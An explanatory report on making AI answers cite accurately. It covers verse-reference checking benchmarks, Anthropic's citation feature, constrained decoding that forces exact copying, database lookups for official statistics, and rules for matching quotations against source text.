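Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026), in *Visual Sanad*, tested whether language models could do a similar job from memory. They made 2,400 images, each showing an English translation of a verse with a chapter and verse number. A quarter of the references were correct. The rest pointed to a nearby verse, a distant verse in the same chapter, or a similarly worded verse elsewhere. The models had to classify each reference as correct or incorrect.

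| Model | False references accepted | True references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.2% | 35.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.2% | 0.3% |

The models almost always read the printed reference correctly, so their errors came from failing to match it to the verse. GPT-4.1 accepted 20 per cent of wrong references to nearby verses but only 3 per cent of those to distant verses in the same chapter. It seems to have recalled the gist of a verse's location, meaning roughly where it belongs in the chapter.

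Some of the images had decorative borders and "verified" headers. Telling the models to ignore these mostly made the weaker ones reject more references, both true and false. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted fewer false references (43 per cent) but rejected more true ones (46 per cent).

A strong model such as GPT-5.5 can check a very famous text from memory, but it may never have learned a sentence from a district health survey. Abtahi and colleagues recommend that systems either retrieve the cited verse from a reliable source before judging the citation or abstain.

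### Passages cut from the supplied document

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2026) reviews 134 papers on ways to tie a model's answers to evidence. In a common commercial method, the model points to a passage and software copies it.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for one such feature, gives the example of a document reading "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A user asks what colour the grass is. Software splits the document into sentences before the model sees it. Claude writes an answer and indicates which sentence supports it. The software converts this into a position, characters 0 to 20, then copies the first sentence from the document and attaches it to the answer, so the model does not generate the quoted passage.

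Anthropic says these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee doesn't cover the model's own sentence, so the model could still write 34 per cent next to a cited passage that gives 37. The model may also leave a claim uncited, so Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that every field has a citation. For PDFs, the software gives page numbers instead of character positions, and it can't cite scanned pages without extractable text.

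Willison credits the developer Matt Yeung with an earlier version of the idea, called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies the quotations so that the model can't rewrite them.

### Output that can only follow the source

Another method lets the model write the quotation but blocks every token that departs from the source. In Štulc and Drchal (2026), *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, the model copies the whole supplied text and puts tags around the parts it selects. At each step, software sets a token's probability to zero unless the token continues the text exactly or forms part of a tag. A model copying "savage pay cuts" can't replace "savage" with "drastic", no matter how high a probability it gives that word.

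Štulc and Drchal ran this method 255,312 times with six open-weight models, on tasks such as finding names in news stories and answers in legal passages. It failed in 56 runs, or 0.022 per cent, each time because the model did not finish its answer. Without the restriction, the models changed the text in about a third of runs with the same prompts. When the researchers instead asked the models to list their selections with a little surrounding text copied from the source, software could not find 8.5 per cent of the selections.

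But the restriction doesn't make the model choose the right words. On legal questions, the selected passages averaged 138 characters, against 63 for the reference answers. The unrestricted list was more accurate on four of the six sets of tasks. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat service doesn't provide. Copying out a long document to mark one sentence is also slow.

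Many systems restrict only the format of the output, for example so that another program can read it. This does not make the wording more accurate. Chen and Ou's own small model, fine-tuned on such interviews, copied 81 per cent of its quotations exactly with a format restriction and 87.5 per cent without one.

### Figures from a database

For statistics, the equivalent is to have the model query a database, which returns the number. Tebrake and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT the source was no substitute. According to Conversable Economist, 34 per cent of its responses were correct when they repeated their request for G7 growth rates in one conversation, and 14 per cent when they supplied the *World Economic Outlook* itself. They made only five attempts with the document, so the difference may not mean much, but there is no sign that supplying it helped. An IMF (2025) article on the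 same problem describes most of the wrong figures as close to the right ones, and therefore harder to notice.

Tebrake and colleagues' alternative, StatGPT, uses a language model to turn a question into a structured query, which software sends to the databases of official statistical agencies. They say users receive the exact published figures "every time". This is a reasonable claim about the number the database returns, but that number answers the question only if the model's query specifies the right series.

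Choosing the right data series is hard for language models. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions about more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands. The tables use codes instead of words, and a separate catalogue explains the codes. Even when given the right tables, GPT-6 Sol selected exactly the right data for only 70 per cent of questions and Llama 4 Maverick for 31 per cent. Finding the tables was also difficult. The better of two search tools placed all the necessary tables among its top five results for 65 per cent of the English questions and 56 per cent of the Dutch ones.

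No model got more than 12 per cent of the answers right by the strictest measure, but that measure understates their ability because it marks a correct number wrong if the expected extra columns are missing.

### Looking up a figure

One of Lageweg and colleagues' questions asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. A system that doesn't let the model write the number could answer it like this:

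1. The model searches the catalogue and picks the table on school size by type of education and religious basis.
2. It translates the question into codes: A025280 for primary schools, A041906 for schools with fewer than 101 pupils, A041917 for Roman Catholic, and 2003SJ00 and 2004SJ00 for the two school years.
3. Software checks that the codes exist in that table and runs the query, which selects the number of pupils for each year and averages them.
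4. The database returns 13,755.
5. Software inserts the number into the answer and prints the table's title and the meaning of each code beside it.

If the model writes the sentence itself, the software should remove the thousands separator from the number and accept the sentence only if the number equals the returned value. If the returned value is 13755, the software should accept "13,755" and reject "13,775".

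The printed labels let the user check the model's choices. Here they show that "small" means fewer than 101 pupils. They also help because the question could be asking for either total enrollment or the average size of a school. No school that small has 13,755 pupils, so the figure must be the total for all such schools, averaged over the two years. A user who wanted the average size of a school needs a different query.

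Simpler tools leave the model fewer choices. For example, a tool in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a country code, an indicator code and a year, and returns a single value.

### Looking up a quotation

Take Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham refuse strike, which put altered words in the mouth of the union leader Sharon Graham. To prevent this, the software needs the full text of the BBC article and a matching rule:

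accept quotation q from document D if N(q) is not empty and appears as one unbroken string in N(D)

N stands for normalisation. For English, it should convert characters to a standard encoding, make curly quotation marks and apostrophes straight, and turn each run of spaces and line breaks into a single space. It should leave letters, digits, capitals and other punctuation alone. The lookup then runs as follows:

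1. Software fetches the article and stores its text, address and date.
2. The model proposes the quotation "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000".
3. Software normalises the quotation and the article, searches for the first in the second, and finds no match.
4. It rejects the quotation and gives the model the sentences in the article that mention £8,000.
5. The model proposes "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000", which matches.
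6. Software copies those characters from the stored article into the answer, with a link and the sentences on either side.
7. The reader confirms that Graham is the speaker.

The rules for normalizing text before matching affect which quotations the software accepts. Chen and Ou remove all spaces, which suits Chinese because it is written without spaces between words. In English, the same rule would accept "now here" for "nowhere". Ignoring punctuation would make 3.7 per cent match 37 per cent. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the software should match each part separately, in order, and show the reader the omitted text, since it may include "not". Very short quotations can match in several places, as the shared openings of Qur'anic verses do, so the software should report every match.

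### What an exact match doesn't check

Software can match a quotation perfectly against the wrong edition. Elnawasany's word list follows Hafs, a traditional reading of the Qur'an. Other accepted readings, such as Warsh, would need their own lists, so a checker using this list could wrongly correct someone who recites accurately from Warsh. The same problem arises with a draft report or a law that has since changed. Software can detect the mismatch only if it records which edition it holds and the user says which one they want.

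A database query can also return a real figure for the wrong year. Statistics Netherlands publishes nearly identical regional tables for different years because municipal boundaries change. If the model had chosen the codes for 2004 and 2005 in the school example, the database would have returned a different average, and the comparison with the answer would still have passed. Lageweg and colleagues point out that definitions also vary, with "green energy" including biomass in some tables but not in others.

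A genuine quotation may also fail to support the claim attached to it. In *Noland*, a matching program would have accepted any real sentence that Mostafavi had quoted for the wrong point. A judgment often sets out an argument before rejecting it, so an accurate quotation can state the opposite of the court's view. Štulc and Drchal warn that users who mistake a guarantee of exact wording for a guarantee of correctness will trust wrong results. A person who reads the sentences around the match can usually judge whether the passage supports the claim.
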